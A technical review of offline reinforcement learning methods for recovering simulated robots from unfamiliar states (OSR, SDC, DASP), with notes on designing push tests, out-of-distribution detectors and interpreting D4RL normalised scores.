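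It is hard to learn to predict every coordinate of a complicated robot's next state. *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023) avoids this by using an inverse dynamics model, which takes a current state and a desired next state and returns an action. Its method, out-of-sample state recovery (OSR), uses this model to predict an action that would take the robot from $\hat s$ to the recorded next state $s'$, and trains the policy to choose a similar action.

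The theory behind OSR assumes a correct inverse model, but the model can fit its training data without learning how to correct a displacement. When the method moves $s$ to $\hat s$, it keeps the recorded action, which led to $s'$ from $s$ and not from $\hat s$. Suppose all the recordings show a robot at 0 trying small actions in both directions. The noise added to its position is unrelated to the action, so the inverse model learns to ignore the position. For a move from 0.2 to 0, it outputs an action of zero, and the robot stays at 0.2. A dynamics model that had learned how far each action moves the robot would give the right correction. The problem is smaller where the recordings cover many neighbouring positions, because the inverse model can then learn from how the action varies between them.

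The same three researchers also built contextual conservative Q-learning (C-CQL), which raises the estimated value of the action the inverse model recommends and lowers that of the action the policy chooses. OSR-v, a variant of OSR, has the same objective.

SCAS, the method of Mao and colleagues, favours returning to recorded states with high estimated values, whereas SDC and OSR treat all recorded states alike.

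Density-aware safety perception (DASP), from *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026), favours any state the recorded data covers well, rather than one particular target. It maximises $\mathbb{E}[\log d(s')]$, where $d$ is the density of the recorded data around the next state $s'$. A single model predicts the next state and estimates its density. DASP stops rewarding higher density above a threshold, because the aim is to reach a well-covered state, not the most crowded one. To check the model, Jiang, Jiang and Tan compared actions from a trained policy with random actions. On HalfCheetah, the safety scores were 0.64 for the trained policy and 0.38 for random actions, close to the 0.61 and 0.37 they got with the true dynamics. This was a fairly easy test, because random actions are easy to recognise.

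### The out-of-sample MuJoCo test

The OSR paper also introduced a displacement test called out-of-sample MuJoCo. Jiang and colleagues trained policies on medium-expert data, then interrupted them with random actions to imitate an external knock. The random actions lasted 5 steps for a slight knock, 10 for a moderate one and 20 for a large one. The table gives normalised scores without a knock and with a large one. RORL is the smoothing method that did well against sensor attacks.

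| Robot | CQL | SDC | OSR | RORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 62.4 → 42.1 | 101.3 → 83.3 | 94.7 → 91.7 | 107.8 → 55.6 |
| Walker2d | 98.7 → 52.0 | 105.3 → 95.6 | 114.3 → 110.1 | 121.2 → 66.5 |
| Hopper | 111.0 → 54.4 | 112.9 → 89.2 | 113.1 → 106.1 | 112.7 → 46.5 |

(The paper's RORL comparison seems to have swapped the Hopper and Walker2d labels, since its OSR figures match the main results only the other way round. The table here puts them back.)

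OSR lost between 3% and 6% of its score, while RORL lost between 45% and 59%. The comparison depended heavily on the strength of the perturbation. At the slight level, which used only five random steps, RORL still scored higher than OSR on HalfCheetah and Hopper, so a test that stopped there would have favoured RORL on those two robots.

It is harder to tell how strong the perturbations were. The paper gives the random actions a magnitude of 0.001, but these robots accept torques between −1 and 1. If the noise was added to the policy's commands, it was far too small to knock the robot over. If it replaced them, the motors were practically off for 0.16 seconds on Hopper and one second on HalfCheetah. The large drops in score fit the second reading better, and the test would then involve a brief loss of motor power rather than a push. Mao and colleagues used much stronger noise in a similar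 test, with a magnitude of 0.5 for up to 40 steps.

Some of OSR's advantage may also come from staying close to the data. In the standard HalfCheetah test, adding plain behavioural cloning to CQL raised its score from 62.4 to 85.7. OSR with no noise in training scored 92.3, and the full method scored 94.7. These comparisons cover only undisturbed episodes. Running CQL with behavioural cloning in the knock test would show how much the recovery training adds.

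OSR, too, can correct only small deviations from the data. Jiang and colleagues trained it with noise between 0.001 and 0.005, and larger noise quickly ruined the policy. On Hopper, raising the noise level $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the undisturbed score from 112.9 to 17.1. When they gave Walker2d 100 steps of random actions instead of 20, it did not recover. They concluded that neither SDC nor OSR can bring a robot back from a state far outside the data, because the data contain no information about how to return.

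In a separate experiment, the robots started in unusual poses. A generative model produced states that resembled the recorded ones but for which the recorded behaviour left the choice of action as uncertain as possible.

| Robot | CQL, recovered | OSR, recovered | CQL, score | OSR, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 33.8% | 69.9% | 20.4 | 40.1 |
| Hopper | 39.1% | 88.8% | 36.5 | 72.0 |
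| Walker2d | 12.6% | 32.4% | 13.1 | 43.3 |

OSR recovered about 2 to 2.5 times as often as CQL. But on Walker2d it still failed to recover from two thirds of these starts, although it had lost less than 4% of its score in the large knock test. A good result on one kind of displacement doesn't necessarily carry over to another, even for the same method and robot.

### Two tests with the same scores

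*Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023) introduces C-CQL along with its own test, noisy MuJoCo. It describes three levels of noise: about 0.001, 0.01 to 0.02, and 0.05 to 0.1. The paper calls the result an observation-noisy environment, so by that description noisy MuJoCo is a sensor test rather than a displacement test.

The published scores cast doubt on that. In eight of the nine combinations of robot and level, CQL's score matches its score in out-of-sample MuJoCo to one decimal place. SDC's scores match in seven. Two different disturbances are unlikely to produce this much agreement by chance, so at least one of the descriptions probably doesn't match the experiment that was run.

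The results differ most on Hopper at the large level. The C-CQL paper reports 74.5 for CQL, 74.3 for SDC and 71.0 for C-CQL, so the new method came last. In the OSR paper, OSR-v, the variant with C-CQL's objective, came first with 105.6, compared with 89.2 for SDC and 54.4 for CQL. Anyone relying on either set of results should rerun the test and publish the code that applies the disturbance.

### DASP and the later rerun

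In the DASP paper, Jiang and colleagues repeated the out-of-sample MuJoCo tests, this time with policies trained on medium data. OSR-10 is OSR with ten value functions. The table again shows scores without a knock and with a large one.

| Robot | RORL | SDC | OSR-10 | DASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 66.8 → 35.4 | 47.1 → 34.0 | 67.1 → 50.8 | 70.4 → 54.6 |
| Hopper | 104.8 → 82.1 | 91.3 → 75.5 | 105.5 → 94.7 | 108.6 → 89.5 |
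| Walker2d | 102.4 → 71.8 | 81.1 → 65.3 | 102.0 → 88.6 | 108.6 → 89.1 |

Across the three levels, DASP scored higher than OSR-10 in seven of nine cases, usually by about a point, but OSR-10 kept a larger share of its undisturbed score in eight of the nine. DASP therefore seems to run slightly better but cope slightly worse with being knocked. The paper prints smaller percentage losses for DASP than these figures imply (for example, 14.4% instead of 18.0% for Walker2d at the large level) because its percentages don't match its own undisturbed scores.

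OSR-10 lost between 10% and 24% here, much more than plain OSR lost after training on medium-expert data. Medium-expert recordings contain at least two gaits, so they probably cover more states. But the two experiments also used different numbers of value functions, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

### When going back is the wrong move

Returning to familiar states makes sense if the data show good behaviour there and the robot can get back safely. Out-of-sample MuJoCo, at least in its original form, makes both conditions easier to meet because half the data came from an expert, the knocks were short, and the physics returned to normal afterwards.

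The case for returning to familiar states is weaker when the data are poor. Suppose a shove leaves HalfCheetah 5 steps from a slow gait that earns 5 per step and 30 steps from a fast gait that earns 11, with no reward on the way. With 500 steps left, returning to the slow gait earns 2,475 and the fast one 5,170. With 40 steps left, the slow gait earns more, 175 to 110. A method based only on how familiar states are can't make this choice. SCAS uses values for this reason, and Jiang and colleagues made a similar objection to SDC when they designed C-CQL to weigh the immediate reward as well.

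Density is an especially doubtful guide when most of the data are bad. If 90% of the recordings come from random actions, the most crowded states may be those of a robot flailing on the ground. Jiang and colleagues tested datasets of a million transitions, 50% to 90% of them from random recordings. CQL, SDC and OSR all did worse as the random share grew, though OSR declined least in most tasks. DASP later held up best on Hopper and Walker2d at 90%, so its threshold and value function apparently prevented the worst outcome. Weighting density too heavily still hurt performance. Raising the weight of DASP's density term from 0.05 to 100 lowered its undisturbed Walker2d score from 108.6 to 85.6.

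The way back to familiar states may also be indirect. SDC, OSR, SCAS and DASP all score an action by the state one step later, which works if each step can bring the robot closer to familiar states. But a stumbling robot may first have to take a long, unfamiliar stride to stay up. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026) addresses this for robots that learn by copying demonstrations and plan several actions at once. Its method, PARS, disturbs the robot's measured state and requires only the later part of the plan to match the demonstration, leaving the early part free for whatever correction is needed. Ordinary noise training keeps the demonstrated actions as the target throughout, much like the shortcut in OSR's inverse model.

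Returning to familiar states is sometimes the wrong response. A Walker2d with a heavy pack on its back has to lean forward to keep its balance. If the data contain only upright walking, a policy that keeps restoring that posture will tip the robot over backwards. Displacement tests don't reveal this mistake because they restore the normal physics after the push. A tester who expects lasting changes to the physics also needs the altered-physics cells of the four-cell design.

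### Value estimates or generalisation

SDC and its successors are based on the assumption that a policy's behaviour in unfamiliar states is worth fixing. Most offline RL researchers have instead tried to improve the value function. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* compares three possible causes of poor performance: inaccurate values, a poor method of turning values into a policy, and bad actions in the states the policy reaches when it runs.

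To separate the first two, the researchers independently varied how much data they used to train the value function and how much they used to train the policy. If performance rises mainly with the amount of policy data, the values were probably not the main obstacle. They did this in eight environments with three ways of learning values and three ways of extracting a policy. One extraction method, AWR, copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those with high values. Another, DDPG+BC, adjusts the policy's action to raise the estimated value, with a penalty for departing from the recorded action.

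DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations, sometimes by a lot. On a cheetah robot with exploratory data, DDPG+BC averaged 101 and AWR 71 with one value method, and 131 and 78 with another. On D4RL's Hopper, the two were nearly equal with the first of those value methods, with DDPG+BC scoring 52 and AWR 53.

The evidence on the third cause comes from the experiment in which further online training improved the policies' actions in the states they visited, but not in recorded states. The researchers proposed two remedies. One is to collect data that cover more states, even if the recorded behaviour is worse. The other is to keep adjusting the policy while it runs, using the value function to improve its actions in the states it reaches.

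The second remedy improved performance, so the value functions contained useful information about new states that the policies had not picked up. This remedy can't help much after a hard shove if the values are also wrong in the states that follow. The first remedy is a simple baseline for judging SDC, OSR and DASP. If plain CQL recovers equally well once its data include some stumbles, and collecting such data is safe, special recovery training is unnecessary.

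Later work fits this account but doesn't test it directly. Jiang and colleagues trained two recovery methods, DASP and OSR-10, and compared them with SPOT, which only restricts actions, using 200,000 to 800,000 transitions of medium data. Both recovery methods outperformed SPOT at every dataset size. The researchers expect unfamiliar states to be less of a problem with very large datasets, although DASP's lead over OSR-10 grew as they added data. More recordings of one gait also may not add new kinds of states. PARS, which has no value function, treats recovery as depending entirely on what the policy has learned. Neither study measured errors in the values and errors in the policy side by side, so the 2024 experiments remain the more direct evidence.

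### Measuring recovery time and falls

Mean return is a poor measure of recovery because a push takes up little of an episode. OSR's 3.7% loss on Walker2d after the large knock equals about 37 steps of reward. That loss could come from every run losing 37 steps of reward, or from one run in 27 falling at the start while the others lost nothing.

Two policies can have the same mean return for opposite reasons. Suppose a robot normally earns a reward of 3 per step, for a return of 3,000, and the tester pushes it at step 200.

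| | Fall rate | Steps of reward lost if it stays up | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10% | 0 | 2,760 |
| Policy B | 0% | 80 | 2,760 |

Policy B is the better choice for any robot that breaks when it falls. The return also depends on when the push happens, since a fall at step 950 reduces it by only 5%. Counting falls within a fixed window after the push, such as 300 steps, avoids this problem.

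Recovery time needs a definition before the test begins. A reasonable one is the number of steps until the robot has stayed in familiar states, at 90% or more of its normal speed, for 50 steps in a row. The speed condition matters because lying on the ground is a familiar state if the dataset contains many falls. Requiring 50 steps in a row avoids counting a robot as recovered when it passes through a normal posture while falling.

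Averaging recovery time over only the successful runs can make a policy look better because it falls more often. Suppose policy C recovers from the easy half of the pushes in 30 steps and falls after the hard half. Policy D also takes 30 steps on the easy half, but recovers from the hard half in 150. The average is 30 steps for C and 90 for D, although D is better. Reporting the share of all runs that have recovered after 50, 100 and 200 steps ranks them correctly. Both policies are at 50% after 50 and 100 steps, but by step 200 D has reached 100% and C is still at 50%.

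The termination rules can also hide a recovery. Hopper's episode ends at a tilt of about 11 degrees, even if the policy could have recovered from 15. Gymnasium lets the tester switch this rule off. Both versions are worth running, because D4RL's Hopper data contain almost nothing beyond the limit and a failure there is less surprising. HalfCheetah's episodes never end early, so the tester has to define a fall, for example as 50 consecutive steps with the torso upside down.

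Some robots would have fallen without a push. To check for this, the tester can save the simulator's state just before the push and run two copies from it, pushing only one. The pushes should come at different points in the stride, because a push in mid-air poses a different problem from a push at landing. The test also needs many pushes. If a robot doesn't fall in ten pushes, its true fall rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a hundred pushes and no falls, that upper limit drops to 3%.

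## Checking that the agent met unfamiliar states

A hard push doesn't always put a robot in an unfamiliar state. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, disturbed four MuJoCo robots by changing their masses, distorting their motor commands and applying outside forces. On Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, the policy lost only 2% of its return even under the severe disturbances. Haider and colleagues attribute this to the policy correcting its errors well enough to stay among states it had already met in training. A tester could easily mistake this for good behaviour in unfamiliar states, although the robot had probably met none. A displacement test must therefore also measure how far the robot's states were from the training data.

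### Four measures of unfamiliarity

The simplest measure is the distance from a state $s$ to the nearest recorded state. Each of the $n$ coordinates is first divided by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in the data, as with sensor errors:

$$d(s) = \min_i \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{s_j - s_{ij}}{\sigma_j}\right)^2},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is coordinate $j$ of recorded state $i$. This needs no training, and the tester can check a surprising result by looking at the two postures side by side. Scoring 400 states against 900,000 recorded ones takes 360 million comparisons, which a computer does in seconds. The weakness is that averaging over coordinates can hide a large difference in one of them. If Hopper's tilt is a full standard deviation from a recorded state and the other ten observations match it exactly, the distance is at most 0.30. For Ant, with 105 observations, it is at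 most 0.10. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, likewise warn that distance-based methods get worse as the number of dimensions grows.

A density model estimates how common states like $s$ are in the data. One version fits a single Gaussian and measures the distance from its centre, allowing for correlations (the Mahalanobis distance). If Hopper's knee and hip always bend together in the data, a posture with only one of them bent gets a large distance, even if both angles are normal on their own. But if the data contain two different gaits, the centre may be a posture that belongs to neither, and the model will still rate it as the most familiar. Kernel density estimation avoids this by placing a small bump of probability around every recorded state, but it works poorly in many dimensions.

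Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared the Gaussian cloud and the kernel method on Ant using AUROC. This is the probability that a disturbed step scores higher than an undisturbed one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The Gaussian cloud reached 0.92 and the kernel method 0.65. The kernel method took about 38 microseconds per step, roughly a thousand times as long as the Gaussian cloud.

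Ensemble disagreement is the spread of predictions from several models trained on different random samples of the data. It estimates epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that more data would reduce. The models can predict either values or next states. RORL already trains ten value functions, so measuring their disagreement adds almost no computation. Mittag and colleagues' dynamics ensemble took about 17 seconds to train and 3 microseconds per step to run. Both versions depend on the action as well as the state, so an odd action in a familiar state can also cause disagreement. Each policy has its own value functions, so the same state can get different scores under different policies.

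The fourth measure, prediction error, compares a learned dynamics model's forecast with what happened. It responds to changed physics even in familiar states, but it can miss an unfamiliar state when the robot's next movement is easy to predict, such as when it falls freely from an unusual height. PEDM, the detector that Haider and colleagues introduced, draws 200 possible next states from each of five networks and uses the error of the closest one. This takes about 222 microseconds per step, compared with less than one for a single network.

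Haider and colleagues' severe disturbances show how differently these measures can behave. The table gives AUROC.

| Measure | Cartpole (return down 2%) | HalfCheetah (return down 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest recorded states | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Density, mixture of Gaussians | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Spread of the ensemble's predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Prediction error (PEDM) | 0.96 | 0.93 |

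Distance failed to detect disturbances on Cartpole, but it may have correctly shown that the robot had not left familiar states. Prediction error did well on both robots because the physics or the motor commands had changed. Mittag and colleagues found a similar difference on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, when they exaggerated every movement by a constant factor. The state-based measures scored 0.54 to 0.55 and ensemble disagreement 0.59, compared with 0.95 for PEDM. Distance or density is therefore the better check for a displacement test, while prediction error is more useful for confirming that a change to the physics took effect.

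### Setting a threshold

To interpret a distance of 0.5, the tester needs to know what distances are normal. The following made-up example uses a Hopper policy trained on 1,000,000 recorded transitions.

1. Set aside whole episodes containing 100,000 transitions. Picking single steps at random would make the distances far too small, because the step 0.008 seconds earlier would often still be in the data.
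2. Draw 10,000 states from those episodes and find the distance from each to the nearest of the other 900,000. The median is 0.12 and the 99th percentile is 0.40, so 0.40 becomes the threshold.
3. Push the robot 400 times and save its state at the moment each push ends. Of these states, 152 (38%) are beyond the threshold.
4. Measure unpushed copies of the same runs at the same moments. Here 12 states (3%) are beyond it.

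The last figure is above 1% because the learned policy doesn't move exactly like the one that made the recordings. The pushes raised the share of unfamiliar states from 3% to 38%, so most pushes still left the robot in a familiar state.

The tester can now calculate separate fall rates for familiar and unfamiliar states. Suppose the robot fell after 61 of the 152 pushes that ended in unfamiliar states (40%) and after 5 of the other 248 (2%). The overall fall rate is 16.5%, but it depends heavily on the mix of pushes. Adding 400 gentle pushes would nearly halve it without any change in the policy.

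The moment of release matters because later states depend on the policy's actions. A toppling robot soon reaches postures missing from the data, but those are a result of the failure. Checking many steps also produces false alarms. If 1% of normal states are beyond the threshold and the steps are independent, a 50-step window has a 39% chance of containing at least one. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) avoid this by recording the highest cumulative score in each held-out episode and setting the threshold at a percentile of those maxima.

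A percentile is also a safer threshold than the highest held-out score, which tends to rise as the tester adds data. Haider and colleagues found the maximum much too high on HalfCheetah, whose long episodes supplied more held-out steps. Their F1 score, which balances missed disturbances against false alarms, was 0.60 with the maximum and 0.83 with the mean. The maximum did better than the mean on the other three robots, so the mean isn't reliably better.

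The unpushed copies in step 4 matter because scores can change during a normal episode. On Cartpole and Pusher, Haider and colleagues' density-based detectors gave high scores to the opening moments, when the robot was still moving into its usual position. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) found an extreme case on LunarLander. A detector that measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate scored 0.90 when disturbed steps were compared with earlier steps of the same run, but 0.54 when they were compared with the same steps of undisturbed runs.

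### Changes of contact and ensembles that agree

Two states can be very close and still differ in whether a foot touches the ground. Suppose Hopper is standing and the tester raises it by 1 centimetre. If its height has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the raised state is 0.03 from the original, less than a tenth of the threshold. But an ankle torque that would have pushed the body forward now just swings the foot.

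The remedy is to read the contacts from the simulator and look for the nearest neighbour only among recorded states with the same contacts. MuJoCo can recompute the contacts for D4RL recordings because they include positions and velocities. Prediction error has the opposite problem and may make an ordinary footfall look unfamiliar, because a learned model's errors tend to rise near contacts even in normal episodes, as Mittag and colleagues note.

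Ensembles can mislead because their members often make the same mistake. In the one-dimensional example, suppose there is a wall at $x = 1.5$ but the recordings stop at 1. Five linear models could fit the data perfectly and all predict that a robot at 1.4 will move to 1.9. Their disagreement would be zero, even though the wall would stop the robot at 1.5.

Haider and colleagues suspect that something similar explains the low scores for ensemble spread in the table. Their experiment doesn't show whether they are right, because the spread doesn't depend on the actual outcome, so changed physics can't affect it directly. Using several models helps when the tester compares their predictions with what happened. On Hopper, Danesh and Fern raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.87 by averaging the errors of five models instead of using one.

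### Choosing test states without favouring a method

Some offline methods use an uncertainty estimate in training, as RORL does in its uncertainty penalty. If a tester picks the states where RORL's own value functions disagree most, the test concentrates on states that RORL's training was designed to handle and leaves out dangerous states where the value functions wrongly agree.

Suppose there are 100 dangerous states and a method's own ensemble flags 60 of them. The method's policy falls from 6 of the flagged states (10%) and 20 of the other 40 (50%), so its overall fall rate is 26%. A rival method's policy falls from 24% of the states in each group. The rival is slightly better overall, but testing only the flagged states would make the first method look better, at 10% against 24%.

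The tester should choose states using a measure that none of the methods uses in training, and fix the list before seeing any results. A density model would be a poor choice for a test that includes DASP, which rewards density directly. If every available measure is related to some method, the tester can select one set of states with each measure and report the results for each set separately, so that readers can at least see how the results depend on the measure.

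Mittag and colleagues took a similar precaution when comparing detectors. Before running any detector, they set the strength of each disturbance by how much it changed a pilot policy's trajectories. As a result, they dropped 15 of 54 combinations of environment and disturbance, some because a higher setting had a weaker effect.

### Equal pushes, unequal exposure

A good policy may resist a push and never reach an unfamiliar state, so the same force can test two policies very differently. In this made-up example, neither policy falls from a familiar state.

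| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes | 400 | 400 |
| Pushes ending in an unfamiliar state | 80 | 200 |
| Falls from those states | 40 (50%) | 60 (30%) |
| Falls per push | 10% | 15% |

Policy A falls less often than policy B, but B seems better at recovering once it reaches an unfamiliar state. B may not be better at recovering, though, because A might reach unfamiliar states only after the worst pushes.

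To compare how well the policies recover, the tester pools A's 80 saved unfamiliar states with 80 drawn at random from B's 200, then starts both policies from all 160 with the force removed. Suppose A falls when started from 40 of its own states and 16 of B's (35% of the total), while B falls from 44 of A's states and 24 of its own (about 43%). A is then better both at avoiding unfamiliar states and at recovering from them.

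Using the same random seed for both policies doesn't have this effect. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues point out that even a disturbed run and its matching undisturbed run can reach different states once the fault begins. A policy with memory also needs a history, which a restored state doesn't include. The tester can supply one by feeding the policy the readings from just before the release.

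The original push test is still worth reporting because avoiding trouble is a useful skill. It measures something different from the restored-state test, and a policy can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Benchmarks for detection

Several benchmarks test the detectors. Danesh and Fern built theirs from Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D in the Bullet physics engine, along with three simpler tasks. Partway through an episode, they introduced one of four sensor faults (noise, shutdown, miscalibration or drift) or one of four dynamics changes (wind from either side, altered gravity or altered motor power). They avoided faults that made the robot fall at once because those are trivial to detect.

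AUROC on the four robots, averaged over four prediction models, was 0.93 to 0.96 for sensor faults but only 0.77 to 0.81 for dynamics changes. Alarms came about five to seven steps after the fault. But the detectors raised alarms on 12% to 15% of normal steps, which is more than a hundred false alarms in a 1,000-step episode.

Haider and colleagues then moved to MuJoCo and concentrated on changed dynamics (results in the earlier table). They also tested minor disturbances of about 1%. On HalfCheetah, every detector scored between 0.47 and 0.53 on these, no better than guessing, but the policy's return didn't fall either, so missing them did little harm.

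Nasvytis and colleagues studied faults that persist from one step to the next, like a smudge on a camera lens. They trained the policy with independent random noise, then tested it with noise that was equally strong but correlated over time. PEDM, which checks one step at a time, did badly. Their own detector, DEXTER, computes hundreds of statistics over the last ten observations and checks whether the combination is unusual. On Acrobot, with strong noise correlated between consecutive steps, DEXTER scored 0.99 and PEDM 0.50.

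The ranking reversed on Cartpole under severe disturbances like those Haider and colleagues had used, with PEDM scoring 0.90 to 1.00 and DEXTER 0.55 to 0.71. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) later replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two, the average of recent readings and their similarity to the latest reading. This cut computation about 600-fold and raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

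The November 2026 comparison by Mittag and colleagues is the broadest, with 15 detectors, six environments and ten separately trained policies in each environment. The table gives AUROC for a selection of the results, and its last column gives the average number of steps before an alarm across all six environments.

| Detector | HalfCheetah | Ant | Mean of six | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 47 |
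| Mahalanobis distance | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 53 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 27 |
| DEXTER | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 46 |
| PEDM | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 13 |
| ACTI | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 11 |

Mittag and colleagues' new detector, ACTI, compares how well one model predicts each step forwards with how well another predicts it backwards. They recommend using only the forward model, because that version had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner. Much of the improvement came from averaging the score over the last 20 steps and correcting for its normal level at each point in the episode.

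We can learn little about displaced robots from these high scores. Three of the four disturbances tested altered the recorded sensor readings after the run, so the robot's body never entered an unusual state. The fourth jammed some of the motors. Mittag and colleagues had also planned to scale the robots' movements to imitate changed physics, but strong scaling made the simulation unstable on HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, so they left those tests out.

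### Noticing an unfamiliar state and acting well in it

A detector's score doesn't measure how well the policy behaves. In the one-dimensional example, a distance check flags $x = 2$ for both the full policy and the cut-off policy, but only the full policy recovers from there. In Cartpole, PEDM detected the severe disturbances almost perfectly, even though the policy needed almost no help to handle them.

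A test report should give the policy's fall rate from unfamiliar states separately from the detector's misses, false alarms and delay. Haider and colleagues add that an alarm is useful only if there is something to fall back on, such as a human operator. If the robot has a fallback controller, the tester should run the policy, detector and fallback together. These tests should include episodes without a push, because a false alarm can interrupt a policy that was doing well.

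A late alarm can cause the fallback to fail. Even ACTI took an average of 11 steps to raise an alarm, or about half a second on HalfCheetah, and a ten-step push is over by then. The fallback controller has to start from whatever state the robot is in when the alarm is raised, so the tester should save those states and check that the controller can recover from them.

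## Reading a D4RL normalised score

Papers on offline reinforcement learning usually summarise a policy's performance as a D4RL normalised score. The score measures average return in the nominal environment, so two policies with the same score can differ greatly in how often they fall and how well they cope with a disturbance.

### From returns to scores

Fu and colleagues define the score as

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

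The random return is an agent's average return over 100 episodes when it draws every action uniformly at random. For Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the expert return comes from an SAC agent trained online. Both returns are constants in D4RL's code, and Chen and colleagues list them for all three robots.

| | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random return (score 0) | −20.27 | −280.18 | 1.63 |
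| Expert return (score 100) | 3,234.3 | 12,135.0 | 4,592.3 |
| Return per point | about 33 | about 124 | about 46 |
| Score for staying upright without moving | 31 | 2 | 22 |

The last row reflects the bonus for staying up, which is worth about 1,000 over a whole episode for Hopper and Walker2d. HalfCheetah has no such bonus. A Hopper with a score of 31 may therefore be staying up without hopping.

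Fu and colleagues introduced the scale to make results comparable across tasks. A return of 3,000 converts to a score of 93 for Hopper, which is close to expert level, but 26 for HalfCheetah, which is poor. The conversion is linear, so it never changes the order of policies tested on the same robot.

Converting between scores and returns is also a quick way to catch mistakes. In Fu and colleagues' table of returns, conservative Q-learning (CQL) earned 2,664.2 on Walker2d-medium and 2,557.3 on Hopper-medium, which convert to normalised scores of 58.0 and 79.2. Their table of normalised scores lists 79.2 for Walker2d and 58.0 for Hopper, so the two entries seem to be swapped.

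### Two Hopper policies that score 80

Suppose a steady Hopper policy hops a little slowly and gets a return of 2,583 in every episode. An erratic policy matches the expert's 3,234 in 78% of episodes but falls early in the other 22%, with a return of 300. Its average return is

$$0.78 \times 3{,}234 + 0.22 \times 300 \approx 2{,}589.$$

| | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 2,583 | 2,589 |
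| Normalised score | 80 | 80 |
| Median return | 2,583 | 3,234 |
| 10th percentile of returns | 2,583 | 300 |
| Episodes that end in a fall | 0% | 22% |

The score of 80 doesn't help in choosing between the steady policy and the erratic one. The steady policy is better for a robot that breaks when it falls, though the erratic one might be preferable if each episode were a separate attempt to cover as much ground as possible and falls did no harm.

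The tester needs episode lengths as well as the list of returns. A policy that hopped at nearly full speed but fell at step 800 in every episode would return about 2,583 each time, as the steady policy does.

A short test can also miss the falls. The erratic policy has an 8% chance of completing ten episodes without falling, and would then score 100.

The figure after a ± sign may not reveal the problem either. The erratic policy's scores have a standard deviation of about 37 points across individual episodes, but papers often report the spread between the averages of several training runs. Averaging over 100 episodes shrinks the falls' contribution to that spread to about 4 points, so a reader could easily mistake a policy reported as "80 ± 4" for a steady one.

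A very large spread is a warning that the mean may not be typical of the individual results. *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports 78.6 ± 38.4 on Hopper's expert data. With a spread that large, the results can't all have been near 79, so some were probably close to the expert's score and others far below it.

### Absolute score or retention

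Suppose policy A scores 110 with a normal torso and 60 with a heavy one, while policy B scores 70 and 58. Retention, the disturbed score divided by the undisturbed one, is 55% for A and 83% for B, even though A scores higher with either torso.

For choosing a policy to use, the absolute score under the expected conditions is the right measure. If the torso is heavy in a share $p$ of episodes, the average scores are

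$$A: 110 - 50p, \qquad B: 70 - 12p.$$

A is ahead for every value of $p$, including 1. B's higher retention has no practical benefit at this load.

Retention is more useful for studying how much damage a disturbance does, or whether a change to the training method reduces that damage. Qiao and colleagues use it this way, counting a method as more robust if it loses a smaller share of its undisturbed performance at the same severity. B is more robust by this definition, even though A still performs better.

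Retention can also be a reason to test a stronger disturbance. If both policies lose points in proportion to the added mass, B overtakes A once the added mass is about 5% greater than in the test. Real policies' scores rarely fall linearly, so this only suggests where to test next.

A policy that performs badly from the start can easily have high retention. A Hopper that stands still with either torso scores 31 both times and retains 100%. A Hopper that hops before the perturbation but only stands after it can keep a third of its score, because it still receives the bonus for staying upright. For robots with this bonus, it helps to calculate retention of forward distance as well.

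The zero point also matters. If HalfCheetah's return falls from 1,000 to −100, retention is −10% when calculated from returns but 14% when calculated from normalised scores, since a score of zero corresponds to a return of −280.18. With $J$ for the average return, the version based on scores is

$$\frac{J_{\text{disturbed}} - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{nominal}} - J_{\text{random}}}.$$

The expert return cancels out, so this kind of retention, unlike a loss measured in points, doesn't depend on how good the reference expert was.

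### Scores above 100

The reference expert is one SAC agent, not the best possible controller, so scores can exceed 100. In Fu and colleagues' original experiments, behavioural cloning scored 111.9 on Hopper's medium-expert data, a return of 3,621. Behavioural cloning only copies recorded actions, so the recordings probably contain better hopping than the reference expert's. Similarly, CQL scored 111.0 on the corresponding Walker2d data.

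*Minari* (2026), the paper on the library that is replacing D4RL, reports that the library's experts achieve 1.34 times the return of D4RL's reference expert on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d. If the random policies' returns are similar, a D4RL score of 100 corresponds to about 75 on Minari's scale for HalfCheetah and 67 for Walker2d. The paper therefore warns against comparing D4RL scores with Minari scores.

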